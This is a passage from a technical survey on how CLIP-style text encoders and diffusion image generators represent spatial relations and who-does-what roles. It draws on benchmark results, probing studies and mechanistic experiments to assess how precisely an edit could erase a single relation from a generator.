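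*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests image generators by checking their images with an object detector, a model that draws a labelled box around each object it finds. It has 553 short prompts, 100 of them about position, such as a request for one object to the left of another. An image for a position prompt passes if the detector finds both objects and the centres of their boxes are far enough apart in the requested direction. In 2023, the best open model passed 15% of the time on position.

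*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) also uses a detector to check positions. An object counts as left of another if its centre is further left, the horizontal distance between the centres exceeds the vertical distance, and their boxes barely overlap. For "in front of" and "behind", a second model estimates depth. The benchmark includes pairs of prompts with the nouns swapped, such as a girl to the left of a horse and a horse to the left of a girl.

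Actions are harder to score, because bounding boxes do not show who is chasing whom. Huang and colleagues used CLIPScore for actions, after finding that it worked best among the metrics that did not use a large multimodal model. That may be partly because the relations they tested include "wear", "hold" and "sit on". If a picture contains a woman and a hat, she is probably the one wearing it. CLIPScore would be much less useful for a picture of a dog and a child, where either could be chasing the other.

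GenEval scores have since risen a great deal. *RAISE* (2026) describes a system that generates images, checks them against the prompt and revises them, and reports an overall score of 0.94. This is the average of six tasks, so the system must have scored above 0.6 on position even if it scored perfectly on the other five.

The old detector may even understate how good the images are. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *GenEval 2* that GenEval matched human judgement well when it came out but has drifted far from it as generators changed. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed the 227 images from the paper's system that GenEval had rejected and judged that 190 met the requirements. The disagreements covered colour, counting and position.

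A high score also doesn't have to come from the text encoder. *Lens* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite each GenEval prompt before passing it to the generator. The language model's instructions are to preserve every required relation and make the scene easy for GenEval to verify. If a generator succeeds only after such rewriting, its encoder may still encode the original short prompt poorly.

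Position remains a weakness on harder prompts. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) tested 23 generators on 1,230 long prompts, with ten questions about each image. The models did well at including the right objects but worse on relative position, on which object hides another, and on cause and effect. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) reports that every relation was correct in 29% of hand-scored images for prompts with three objects and two relations, but in only 7% for prompts with five objects and three relations. Much of that drop occurs because three relations must be correct instead of two. If relations succeeded independently, the rates would correspond to about 54% and 41% per relation.

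Newer encoders have not removed the problem from simple prompts either. *Draw and Tell* (2026) used prompts such as "a bottle right of a train" to compare control versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.2 [klein], a small version of FLUX.2, with versions also trained to describe the scene they were drawing. Among pairs where only one image passed, 39 of the control's failures showed both objects in the wrong relation, while eight lacked the object to be placed. The boxes around objects overlapped far more in rejected images than in accepted ones, so many failures were probably crowded or merged objects rather than clean reversals of left and right.

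For role reversal, the evidence on current generators is less direct. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) documents images in which the order of mention determines who does what. For example, a generator can swap the roles in "The camel is looking up and the horse is looking down". *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), which has an agent plan and revise images, includes long instructions for chasing scenes. The agent must name the pursuer and the target explicitly, point the pursuer's gaze at the target, and show signs of alarm only in the target. Small animals chasing larger ones are treated as a special case. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* improves results for rare directions by fine-tuning on intermediate scenes such as "mouse chasing cheese", but finds that models still do poorly when a relation involves more than two participants.

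The weakness has therefore shrunk for two objects in a stated position, but it persists for crowded scenes and probably for unusual roles. The standard benchmarks barely test roles, so it is unclear how large the weakness is for them in the best generators.

### Measuring whether an edit removed the relation

Suppose a developer edits a generator to stop it from drawing "a dog chasing a child". Afterwards, the prompt might produce a child chasing a dog, a dog sitting beside a child, or a child alone. An evaluator who scores each picture against the original prompt with CLIPScore will probably see a clear drop only for the last one, because CLIP is far better at detecting missing objects than changed relations. An evaluator who treats a larger drop as better erasure will therefore rate an edit that removes dogs above one that removes only the chase.

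Winoground's image score also compares pictures against a fixed prompt, and CLIP scored well below chance on it. The evaluator could instead score one picture against both captions and take the difference. This removes the effect of one image scoring higher across captions in general, but CLIP's text score on Winoground was only 30.8%, so the difference would often have the wrong sign.

Garg and Shani compared photographs with true captions and with false ones made by changing a single concept. CLIP gave the true caption the higher similarity score 61.6% of the time when the change was to a colour, but only 34.0% of the time when it was to a spatial relation. Because the false caption scored higher in about two thirds of the spatial cases, the score cannot serve as evidence that a relation is present or absent, however many images the evaluator averages.

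CLIP can also react strongly to changes in wording that preserve meaning. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ranked about a million video frames for 190 search queries, then altered the queries. Shuffling words changed the rankings less than cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords. Paraphrases and synonyms changed them a lot. In a contrast set, CLIPScore could therefore differ between a target and its paraphrase for reasons unrelated to the edit.

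Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval, which uses an object detector, and CLIPScore with human annotators. GenEval agreed with the annotators on 83% of images and CLIPScore, with a threshold tuned for each task, on 80%. Annotators agreed with each other on 88%. The two metrics' overall figures are close because CLIPScore was slightly better on single objects and colours, while GenEval was clearly better on position. A detector also helps in evaluating edits because it records missing objects separately from wrong relations.

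For actions, an evaluator can use a model that answers questions about images. TIFA uses a language model to turn the prompt into small questions, which a second model answers from the image. BVQA, which Huang and colleagues built on the image-reading model BLIP, splits the prompt into noun phrases, turns each into a question, and multiplies the probabilities of "yes". For "a green bench and a red car", the questions are about a green bench and a red car. This works for colours, but for "a dog chasing a child" the questions would be only about a dog and a child, so the score would be the same whichever one was chasing the other.

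TIFA's design does not have this limit, since it could include the question "Is the dog chasing the child?", but its accuracy still depends on the model that answers. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, a version of BLIP trained for question answering scored only 47.8% on photographs of household objects. Newer models are stronger, but they may answer from what usually happens instead of what the picture shows. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) tests open models for this bias using pictures in which subject and object have traded roles, as they should in images generated from a swapped-role prompt.

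Huang and colleagues also tried multimodal language models as judges of actions. On their scale, an image scores 100 if everything is right and 60 if some elements are present but the action is wrong. If an edit removes only the action, images for the target prompt should therefore score about 60. A developer who aimed for zero would have to remove the participants as well. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues prefer to combine separate judgements about parts of the image. Their method, Soft-TIFA, matches human judgement more closely than a single score for the whole image.

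People remain the best judges of roles, although their answers depend on the question. Winoground's crowdworkers saw one image and one caption at a time and answered whether they matched. For a picture of a child looking at people through a magnifying glass, all ten accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them", although the intended caption was "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass". Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* that the choice of prompts and the way people give ratings affect which automatic metric looks best.

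For the dog and the child, raters could say whether each is present, whether either is chasing the other, and which one is the chaser. Their answers would distinguish a missing participant from a missing or reversed chase. Content filters in commercial generators can interfere with this test. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) collected human ratings of DALL-E 3's images for prompts such as "a rabbit chasing a tiger", but reversing the roles triggered new policy warnings, and the researchers had to revise 15 prompts. If a filter blocks the swapped prompt, the evaluator cannot tell whether the edit damaged the model's ability to depict it.

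### Right and wrong answers for other reasons

A model can answer correctly without representing the relation. SugarCrepe removed two cues that text-only models exploited, but other word statistics may remain. A generator can draw "a dog chasing a cat" correctly without using word order, because the dog is usually the one chasing. In Garg and Shani's results, SigLIP had the highest score of the three models on replaced relations, but their probe recovered less about the relation from its text vectors than from either CLIP model's.

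A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, because the similarity depends on both encoders and on how their outputs line up. The text vector may contain the roles in a form that the comparison with the image does not use. The error may also come from the image encoder. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) found single neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to several shapes and colours at once. Features that shared more neurons tended to be harder to tell apart in the image embeddings, although the correlation was weak.

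These limits make benchmark scores especially weak evidence about an edit to CLIP itself. CLIP's ARO score of 51.8% is already close to chance, so an edit that removed all information about roles could leave the score nearly unchanged.

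## What probes find inside text encoders

A probe tests an encoder's vectors without comparing them to an image. A researcher encodes many prompts and, without changing the encoder's weights, trains a small classifier to predict something about each prompt from its vector, such as which of two animals is chasing the other. If the classifier also succeeds on new prompts, the vectors contain information about who is chasing whom.

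### What a probe can and cannot prove

A probe's success may come partly from the probe itself, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed comparing each probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task with arbitrary labels. The gap is the probe's selectivity. Multi-layer probes with popular settings had very low selectivity, while linear probes were fairly selective.

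*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A safety edit that deletes information the generator never uses would not change any pictures.

Failure proves less than success does. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, make this precise for images. Let $O$ be the property of interest, $Z$ the vector and $\mathcal{L}$ the probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new data. This loss is never smaller than the uncertainty that remains about $O$ once $Z$ is known, so

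$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z) \ge H(O) - \mathcal{L} .$$

A probe gives a lower bound on the information in a vector, and a better probe may raise that bound. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes nonlinear probes that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages.

Roles may be especially easy to miss. In a tensor product representation, a vector stores "a dog chasing a child" by multiplying each participant's vector $f$ by the vector $r$ of its role:

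$$h = f_{\text{dog}} \otimes r_{\text{chaser}} + f_{\text{child}} \otimes r_{\text{chased}} .$$

A linear probe can identify the chaser because multiplying $h$ by a suitable fixed vector cancels the second term and leaves $f_{\text{dog}}$. Finding which role a given participant fills is harder when the participant changes from prompt to prompt. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) notes that the probe then has to multiply parts of the vector together instead of weighting each part separately.

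A single vector can hold roles in this form. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subjects and objects drawn from the same list of 77 occupations. Linear probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy in all six models tested, including three modern text-embedding models that produce one vector per text. Results from studies of CLIP are less encouraging, although those studies address different questions.

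### Rebuilding captions from one vector

In an early study, *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained the language model T5 to reconstruct a whole caption from its pooled embedding alone. They trained it on web captions and tested it on 18,100 simple prompts. They paired nouns at random, which gave prompts like "a crab lifting a rhino", so T5 could rarely guess each noun's role from what usually happens. A reconstruction counted as correct only if it matched the prompt exactly.

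The decoder rebuilt 13.2% of prompts from CLIP ViT-B/32 and 28.5% from the larger ViT-L/14. When Kamath and colleagues trained a separate encoder to compress captions into one somewhat longer vector, the decoder rebuilt 92.9%, so the size of the vector was not the obstacle.

Averaged over four CLIP-style encoders, the exact-match rates for the main types of prompt were 44.8% for adjectives, 33.7% for verbs, 27.8% for spatial terms and 18.9% for temporal terms such as "before" and "after". The spatial figure combines prompts that place a single object in the frame, such as "a cat on the left", with prompts that relate two objects, such as "a cat to the left of a dog". The encoders averaged about 43% on the first kind and 12% on the second. For verbs there was almost no gap, with 34% for prompts like "a cat yawning" and 33% for prompts like "a cat chasing a dog".

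Exact match also penalises errors that have nothing to do with relations. The table compares prompts that name two objects with prompts that relate them, and now includes all the spatial relations tested. Each column heading is an example of that prompt type, and the values are percentages. NegCLIP is a CLIP model fine-tuned with word-shuffled captions as negative examples, RoBERTa-CLIP has a text encoder that was first trained on text alone, and SBERT is a text-only sentence encoder.

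| Encoder | a cat and a dog | a cat to the left of a dog | a cat chasing a dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.4 | 17.8 | 37.2 |
| NegCLIP | 52.8 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| RoBERTa-CLIP | 47.6 | 34.0 | 48.8 |
| SBERT | 56.0 | 44.8 | 48.8 |

CLIP ViT-L/14 already failed on half of the prompts with no relation, so its 37.2% on actions is only a modest further drop. Spatial relations lowered its score much more. Adding an action did not lower RoBERTa-CLIP's score. If its decoder had been guessing who was chasing whom, it would have needed to get every word right in nearly 98% of prompts to score 48.8%. This encoder's pooled embedding therefore almost certainly encodes roles at least some of the time. The same reasoning is inconclusive for CLIP ViT-L/14, which would have needed all the right words in only 74% of prompts.

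The reconstructions also helped predict how the whole model would do with images. Kamath and colleagues gave CLIP ViT-L/14 two images and two captions that differed in one word. When the decoder had failed to rebuild either caption, CLIP failed to pick the right image for both captions 96% of the time. It still failed 59% of the time when both reconstructions were correct. The text vector can therefore contain the information needed to tell the captions apart without CLIP using it to match them to images.

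### Changing one relation at a time

Garg and Shani tested the narrower question of whether a probe can identify the new relation from a caption's vector after one relation in the caption is changed. They took photographs that people had annotated with objects, colours and relations, and turned each photograph's annotations into a caption of up to five template sentences, such as "A walking giraffe is near a standing ostrich." They then made a copy of the caption with one concept changed, for example "on" to "beneath" or "red" to "blue". This gave 1,491 pairs for spatial relations and 2,400 for colours.

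They trained a linear probe to name the relation or colour using only the original captions, then applied it to edited captions from other photographs. If $\tilde{x}$ is an edited caption, $\tilde{y}$ its new label, $h$ the encoder, $f$ the probe and $|\mathcal{C}|$ the number of possible labels, the score is

$$\Pr[f(h(\tilde{x})) = \tilde{y}] - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} .$$

A score of zero means the probe did no better than chance. For comparison, Garg and Shani trained the same probe on bag-of-words counts. The new relation word appears in the edited caption, so a probe on an encoder that merely preserved its input should do at least as well as the probe on word counts.

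These edits hardly moved CLIP's end-of-text state. Its cosine similarity with the original was 0.992 when the relation changed and 0.943 when the colour changed. The table gives the scores for CLIP ViT-B/32.

| What the probe received | Colour | Spatial relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End-of-text state | +0.312 | +0.070 |
| Average of all token states | +0.309 | +0.093 |
| States of the changed word only | +0.917 | +0.930 |
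| Word counts | +0.332 | +0.372 |
| Highest possible score | +0.917 | +0.938 |

The end-of-text state kept 94% of the word-count signal for colours but 19% for spatial relations. On one split of the data, the probe gave the same answer for the original and edited captions in 86% of spatial cases, compared with 51% of colour cases.

These captions are much longer than "a child drinking wine", which accounts for part of the loss. A five-sentence caption can name five relations, and nothing in it marks the one the probe should identify. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, word counts reached the highest possible score of +0.938, and the end-of-text state rose to +0.487, or 52% of the word-count signal. At +0.487, the probe identified the new relation out of 16 about 55% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. For colours, CLIP kept 98% of the word-count signal. On human-written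 descriptions, which were also short, it kept 97% of the colour signal and 31% of the spatial signal.

Some of the remaining errors are mix-ups between relations with nearly the same meaning, such as "above" and "over", and would hardly matter for a safety edit. When Garg and Shani merged these near-synonyms in the long captions, CLIP kept 60% of the word-count signal, compared with 18% on the same split without merging. They did not repeat this for single sentences, where the figure could be even higher.

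Neither a wider encoder nor a more flexible probe closed the gap. CLIP's spatial score was slightly lower with 768-dimensional text vectors (+0.053 for ViT-L/14 and +0.045 for a version trained on larger images) than with the 512-dimensional vectors of ViT-B/32 (+0.066). A probe with two hidden layers raised the ViT-B/32 score only to +0.086. SigLIP's vectors moved twice as far as CLIP's when a relation changed, but its score was only +0.038, so a larger movement doesn't mean that the vector records the new relation better.

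The main tests cover only spatial relations, whereas "drinking" is an action. In a separate analysis, Garg and Shani trained a probe to classify relations as spatial, part-whole or action. After they replaced a spatial relation with an action, the probe classified only 8.7% of captions as "action", compared with 33% expected from random guessing. This suggests that text encoders represent actions no better than spatial relations in long captions, though the other sentences may have led the probe to keep predicting "spatial". In Kamath and colleagues' tests of short prompts, by contrast, CLIP ViT-L/14 did much better on actions than on positions.

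### Knowing the relation word and knowing the roles

The score of +0.930 at the changed word's own tokens shows only that a probe can identify the word "on" from the state for "on", much as it can identify "red" from the state for "red". This is easy because the encoder builds each token's state from that token. A probe could find "chasing" in both "a dog chasing a child" and "a child chasing a dog" without identifying who the chaser is.

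CLIP's masking also prevents the relation word's state from holding the full relation. In "a dog chasing a child", the state for "chasing" may reflect "dog" but cannot reflect "child". Any complete record of the roles must be in a later state, such as the end-of-text state.

To test for roles, Garg and Shani took 1,280 single-sentence captions and swapped only the two objects in each, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat". They then trained a probe on end-of-text states to tell originals from swaps. It was right 57.4% of the time on new captions. A classifier using only word counts could not beat 50%, so the vectors contain some trace of the objects' order. Without symmetric relations such as "beside", the probe's accuracy was 55.4%.

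However, the 57.4% may understate how much the vectors hold. Suppose a vector recorded the order perfectly, and a linear probe gave each noun $x$ a weight $a(x)$ as the first object and $b(x)$ as the second. The two captions share everything else, so the difference between their scores is

$$[a(x) + b(y)] - [a(y) + b(x)] = g(x) - g(y), \qquad g = a - b .$$

The probe can classify both captions correctly only if the first noun in the original has the higher $g$. In effect, it has to rank nouns by how often they come first. This works for "a cup on a table", since cups are usually on tables, but not for "a man behind a woman", where either order is plausible and nothing marks one as the original. The probe could therefore score far below 100% even if the encoder recorded the order perfectly. It would be fairer to test whether the probe can identify which noun comes first, as Zhang and McCoy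 did when they probed for the subject.

Older evidence also suggests that CLIP's embeddings retain a trace of word order. *Lang3DSG* (2023) embedded 19,683 sentences with CLIP, one for each combination of a subject, a relation and an object. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the sentences clustered mostly by subject and somewhat by object. If CLIP encoded only a bag of words, the subject and object would affect the clustering equally, so its embedding must depend on which noun comes first. The map is only a rough guide, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts distances.

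### Attributes are easier to recover

Probes do much better at finding which colour belongs to which object. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used captions such as "red cube and blue sphere" with matching computer-generated images. CLIP ViT-L/14 chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 58% of the time. But linear probes that picked a given object's colour from eight options were right 100% of the time on text embeddings and 96% on image embeddings, compared with 12% by chance.

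The information was present on both sides, but the two encoders stored it in different directions. The weights of the image and text probes had a cosine of only 0.20. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained a single matrix $A$, which they call LABCLIP, and left both encoders unchanged:

$$s = \langle f_{\text{image}},\, A f_{\text{text}} \rangle .$$

Training the linear map $A$ to prefer correct captions over ones with swapped colours raised accuracy on new scenes from 58% to 95%, and the cosine between the probes' weights rose to 0.75. On two other synthetic datasets, accuracy rose from 53% to 97% and from 50% to 94%. A linear map cannot add information to a vector, so the text embeddings must already have encoded which colour belonged to which object.

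The perfect text score is less impressive than it looks, because text encoders seem to retain a good deal about which words belong together without learning to. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to report which colours a scene contains, with no need to link them to objects. A probe still read the links correctly from these text embeddings 85% of the time. If the embeddings had held only the colours, the probe would have had to guess whenever the two colours differed, and would have been right about 56% of the time, so the control was not a true bag of words. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that a probe could identify 60% of colour-object combinations even from a text encoder with random weights.

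Kamath and colleagues' decoder did far worse with the same CLIP model. On prompts that assign attributes to particular objects, it put the words in the wrong order in 55.5% of the cases where it recovered all of them. The difference probably comes from the training. Koishigarina and colleagues trained their probes on a single sentence pattern with three shapes and eight colours, and each colour-shape pair in the test also appeared in training, although in other scenes. Kamath and colleagues trained their decoder on ordinary web captions and tested it on unfamiliar prompts.

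CLIP seems to store these links in a way that does not generalise well. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from a list of colours and shapes. For colour-shape pairs outside the training set, the predicted embeddings usually showed the right colours and shapes but were much worse at showing which went together. LABCLIP also did poorly, scoring 1.29% on a dataset that kept some pairs out of training entirely.

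### Why relations are harder

Uselis and colleagues' results suggest why CLIP can preserve colours but lose roles, such as who is chasing whom. They found that CLIP's embedding of a two-object caption is close to a sum of one vector per coloured object, which explained 90% of the variation between captions. "Red cube" plus "blue sphere" gives a different sum from "blue cube" plus "red sphere", so the embedding keeps track of which object is which colour. If CLIP also adds up the parts of a relation, "dog", "chasing" and "child" would give the same sum whoever is chasing. Letting each object's vector depend on whether it came first or second raised the figure only to 92%, so order had little effect on the embedding. These captions joined two objects with "and", so the prediction about relations was not tested directly.

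CLIP's pooled embeddings hold more information about position than its similarity scores reflect. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained LABCLIP only on exchanged attributes and nouns, its accuracy on Kamath and colleagues' photographs of household objects stayed at 31%, where chance is 25%. Training it on half of the photographs raised accuracy on the other half to 54%. But the captions in this test differ only in the preposition, so the test measures how well the model distinguishes relation words and doesn't show whether the embeddings record roles.

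The token states, however, together retain nearly everything needed to work out the roles. Garg and Shani's results show that a relation word is identifiable at its own position, and Spingarn and colleagues found that a token's position in the prompt can be read accurately from its state. A network that reads every state could recover the words and their order, and from these infer who is chasing whom. Huang and colleagues likewise found that in image encoders, the single summary vector held less than half of the information about which features belonged to which object, while the vectors for individual image patches held almost all of it.

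This does not mean that the encoder has worked out the roles, because the prompt also contains the words in order, and a list of words with their positions is little more than a copy of it. *A Bag of Concepts?* similarly distinguishes information that affects what a model reports about roles from the computation that assigns them. The studies of CLIP's token states show that the information needed to assign roles is present, but they do not identify a vector that represents "the dog is the chaser".

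Simple measurements of token states can miss links that a trained probe would find. *TIE* (2026) compared the final CLIP states of attributes with those of the objects they described and of other objects in the same prompt. On standard similarity measures, the scores for matched and unmatched pairs overlapped heavily. Attention in the encoder's first layer gave a weak signal, separating the pairs with an AUC of 0.648 (0.5 is chance) after correction for the distance between the words.

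The weakness of the pooled vector still matters for generators that use CLIP, because much of a prompt's content can reach the image through the end-of-text state. In *Follow the Flow* (2025), SDXL-Turbo produced images that matched the prompt 62% of the time from this state alone and 73% from the full prompt. But that test covered prompts in general, and an image can match many prompts by showing the right objects, even if the end-of-text state doesn't encode who does what.

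"Barely represent" therefore fairly describes how CLIP's similarity score treats relations, and what its pooled vector retains about spatial relations in a long caption. It is too strong for a short prompt, where a probe can identify the relation more than half the time. For roles, the pooled vector contains at least a weak trace, and the tests so far do not show how much more there is. The token states preserve the words and their order, so an edit that acts on all of them together has enough information to distinguish "a dog chasing a child" from "a child chasing a dog". An edit that acts only on the state for "chasing" lacks information about who is being chased.

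## How image generators use the relation in a prompt

Researchers learn what a generator uses, and not only what a probe can read, by changing or blocking one part of the computation and comparing the images before and after. If the generator still draws one object above another when the state for "above" is blocked, it must get the relation from somewhere else.

### Two ways to draw "above"

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) ran such experiments on small generators they trained from scratch. Each training image showed two different shapes, one red and one blue, chosen from a circle, a triangle and a square, with a caption such as "red square is above blue circle". The test prompts used eight relations: left, right, above, below and the four diagonals. The generators were diffusion transformers, which denoise an image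 as a sequence of patches. Text reached the patches only through cross-attention.

Wang and colleagues varied the text encoder. One version used T5. Another gave each token a fixed random vector plus a signal for its position in the prompt, so no word's vector depended on the other words. A third left out the position signal, which turned the prompt into a bag of words.

The bag-of-words version drew the right relation in 20.7% of images, compared with 84.3% for random vectors with positions. In 41.5% of its images, each described object appeared exactly once, and the relation was right in half of these. This is the collapse described earlier, and you would expect it if the generator had information that one shape was above the other but not which one was on top.

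With positions added, the generator solved the task in two stages. Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which compute separate attention weights. One head in an early layer linked the patches of the first object to the relation word. It was active from the first denoising step, when the image was still pure noise. For "above", its attention was strongest at the top of the image and faded towards the bottom, which marked where the first object should go. A head two layers later used the shape words to fill in the right shape there. When Wang and colleagues fed the first head's output directly into the second, the marked patches attended to the word "square". Without that output, no clear pattern appeared.

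Blocking the first head's access to the relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while blocking other heads made almost no difference. Blocking the second head's access to the object words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. A developer could therefore impair this generator's ability to position objects while mostly preserving their shapes, but the damage would affect every pair of objects.

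The T5 version worked differently because T5's self-attention had evidently copied the relation into other tokens' states before the generator read any of them. Wang and colleagues hid one token state at a time from the generator after T5 had processed the whole prompt. Hiding the relation word had little effect. Hiding the word for the first shape lowered relation accuracy by 15%, and hiding the word for the second lowered shape, colour-binding and relation accuracy by 50%.

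These masking results do not prove that the relation is encoded in the second shape's word. An image counts as correct on the relation only if both objects are present, so losing the second shape would lower the relation score wherever the relation is encoded. Changing that word's state without removing the word gives better evidence.

### Changing the relation inside an object's word

Wang and colleagues approximated the state of the second shape's word as a sum:

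$$V^*_{\text{shape2}} \approx \mu + V_{\text{shape2}} + V_{\text{colour2}} + V_{\text{shape1}} + V_{\text{rel}} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state over all prompts, and each other term is the typical shift associated with one feature of the prompt. For example, $V_{\text{lower left}}$ is roughly the average state in "lower left" prompts minus the overall average. The sum explained 73.2% of the variation between states. The shape term explained 37.5% that no other term could, and the relation term 12.1%. Before cross-attention, the generator passes text states through its own small network, which raised the relation's share to 21.3% and lowered the shape's to 14.9%. The generator apparently learned during training to amplify the relation.

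They then edited the state for "square" in the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square":

$$V'_{\text{square}} = V^*_{\text{square}} - V_{\text{lower left}} + 3\,V_{\text{lower right}} .$$

The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. This is the most encouraging result for precise erasure in these experiments, because it changes a relation inside an object's word without changing the object. But the evidence is a set of example images, with no success rate, and the new relation had to be inserted at three times its normal strength.

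The experiment also differs from a safety edit because it affected only the prompt that Wang and colleagues chose to change. $V_{\text{lower left}}$ is an average over all pairs of shapes, so an edit to the weights that removed this direction would remove "lower left" for all of them. Similarly, an edit aimed at "a child drinking wine" would remove drinking, whoever drinks and whatever they drink. To erase only one relation tuple, an edit needs something specific to that combination. The sum has no such term, so the edit would have to use the 27% of variation that the sum leaves unexplained, or a gate that detects the participants.

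An edit is more likely to distinguish swapped roles. In "red square is to the lower left of blue circle", the "lower left" component would be in the state for "circle" instead of "square", so an edit could tell the two prompts apart by which noun's state contains it. In "a dog chasing a child", the state for "child" would similarly contain a "chased" component. It is unknown whether actions work this way, because the study only included positions.

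### A stray "the"

The T5 version was fragile. The table gives relation accuracy in percent for the largest version of each generator, including one with a CLIP encoder. The training captions had no article before either object.

| Text encoder | square is above circle | square is above the circle | the square is above the circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors with positions | 84.3 | 86.2 | 83.3 |
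| T5 | 80.8 | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIP | 75.9 | 78.2 | 79.4 |

With "the" added before the second object in the prompt, the T5 version still drew the right objects, but it placed the first an average of 34 pixels to the left of the second in an image 128 pixels wide, whatever the prompt asked for. Wang and colleagues traced this to the second shape's state. The extra word shifted that state along some of the same directions that encode relations, which changed where the generator placed the objects.

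They conclude that storing a relation in an object's word is brittle, but the CLIP results complicate this explanation. In a smaller CLIP version, hiding the relation word also did little and hiding the second shape's word did the most damage, so the relation seems to be in the object's word there too. Yet the word "the" did no harm. The brittleness may therefore come from how T5's states respond to an article, or from training on a single sentence pattern, rather than from the storage itself.

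The T5 result still points to a risk for edits. If one article can imitate a relation, a developer who finds the direction for "above" using one phrasing may miss it in another. The edit would then fail on paraphrases, and the developer would need to estimate the direction from many phrasings.

### Evidence from larger generators

Commercial and openly released generators learn from far more varied captions, and the evidence on them is weaker. Wang and colleagues tried their methods on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator with a similar design. It positioned objects so poorly that only eight of 30 object pairs gave usable results. On the best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", they hid one token at a time and found most of the spatial information in the relation word and some in the nouns. This result is closer to what they found in the random-vector model than in their own T5 model,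 but it comes from only one prompt.

Yu and Lu (2025), in *LINA*, also found that relation words matter in large pretrained generators. They tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a version of FLUX.1 on prompts such as "A blue ball on a square mirror". They replaced the states of relation words, including verbs and prepositions, with those at the same positions in an empty prompt. The objects still appeared in 91.8% of images, down from 94.3%, but the share with the expected physical effect, such as a reflection in the mirror, fell from 80.4% to 5.2%.

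This is indirect evidence that the relation is in the relation word, because the score counts reflections and similar effects, not whether the ball is on the mirror. When Yu and Lu blanked the objects and their attributes instead, the score rose to 92.5%, because a reflection counted even without the ball. Their method for improving images gives some more direct support. It strengthens the relation words' states, among other changes, and raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's success on a subset of Winoground prompts from 54.4% to 79.5%. With only the other changes, success was 60.2%.

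These results fit Spingarn and colleagues' experiment, where the stripped-down states resemble Wang and colleagues' random vectors with positions. A generator may learn to use a noun's state for the relation only when its training captions are uniform enough for that state to indicate the relation reliably.

In pretrained generators, nouns sometimes take in information from other words. *Follow the Flow* tested this in FLUX schnell by generating images from one item's states at a time. In 89% of 15,950 pairs, the item's image showed no sign of the other item. The test covered nouns and adjectives and checked only whether the other item appeared, so it would have missed a relation stored in a noun. *Follow the Flow* also corrected misreadings by replacing states. Given "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the generator drew a zebra crossing. Replacing the states for "standing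 zebra" with those from a prompt containing only those two words made it draw the animal. Across a set of similar prompts, this cut misreadings from 94% to 14%. The same replacement could test for relations. If replacing the states for "child" with those from a prompt containing only that word still gives a child, but no longer one being chased, the original states for "child" held the relation.

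The best place to intervene also depends on the encoder. An early method, causal tracing, corrupts a prompt and then restores one internal state at a time to see which one brings back the original image. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) found such a state in Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, in the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found one only in generators with a single CLIP encoder, and not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or DeepFloyd, which uses T5. This tracing covered objects, styles and similar attributes, and a relation could be spread across more states.

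Qwen-Image, a newer generator, uses a large language model as its encoder and wraps each prompt in a fixed chat template. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the template's tokens leave the encoder with almost no prompt-specific content. The prompt's content enters the image in the first layer of the diffusion transformer, and the template tokens pick it up from the image in the second. Later layers use these tokens to keep track of which object to draw. When Li and colleagues blocked the template tokens from receiving information from the image, the object disappeared within two layers. Blocking information from the prompt's words changed little.

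Li and colleagues traced two objects, an apple and a banana, but did not trace a relation. If relations take the same route through the network, an edit to how later layers read the word "chasing" would come too late. Their pruning test weakly suggests that relations do. After the first fifth of the denoising steps, they removed the quarter of attention heads that attend most to the prompt's words, and the overall GenEval score fell only from 76.1 to 74.7. Position is one of GenEval's six tasks, so its score cannot have dropped by more than about eight points unless other tasks improved. Yu and Lu similarly found that in 97.8% of successful mirror images, the correct structure was visible within the first two to four of 28 steps. An edit to the denoising network would probably have to change these early steps.

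### Pulling swapped prompts apart

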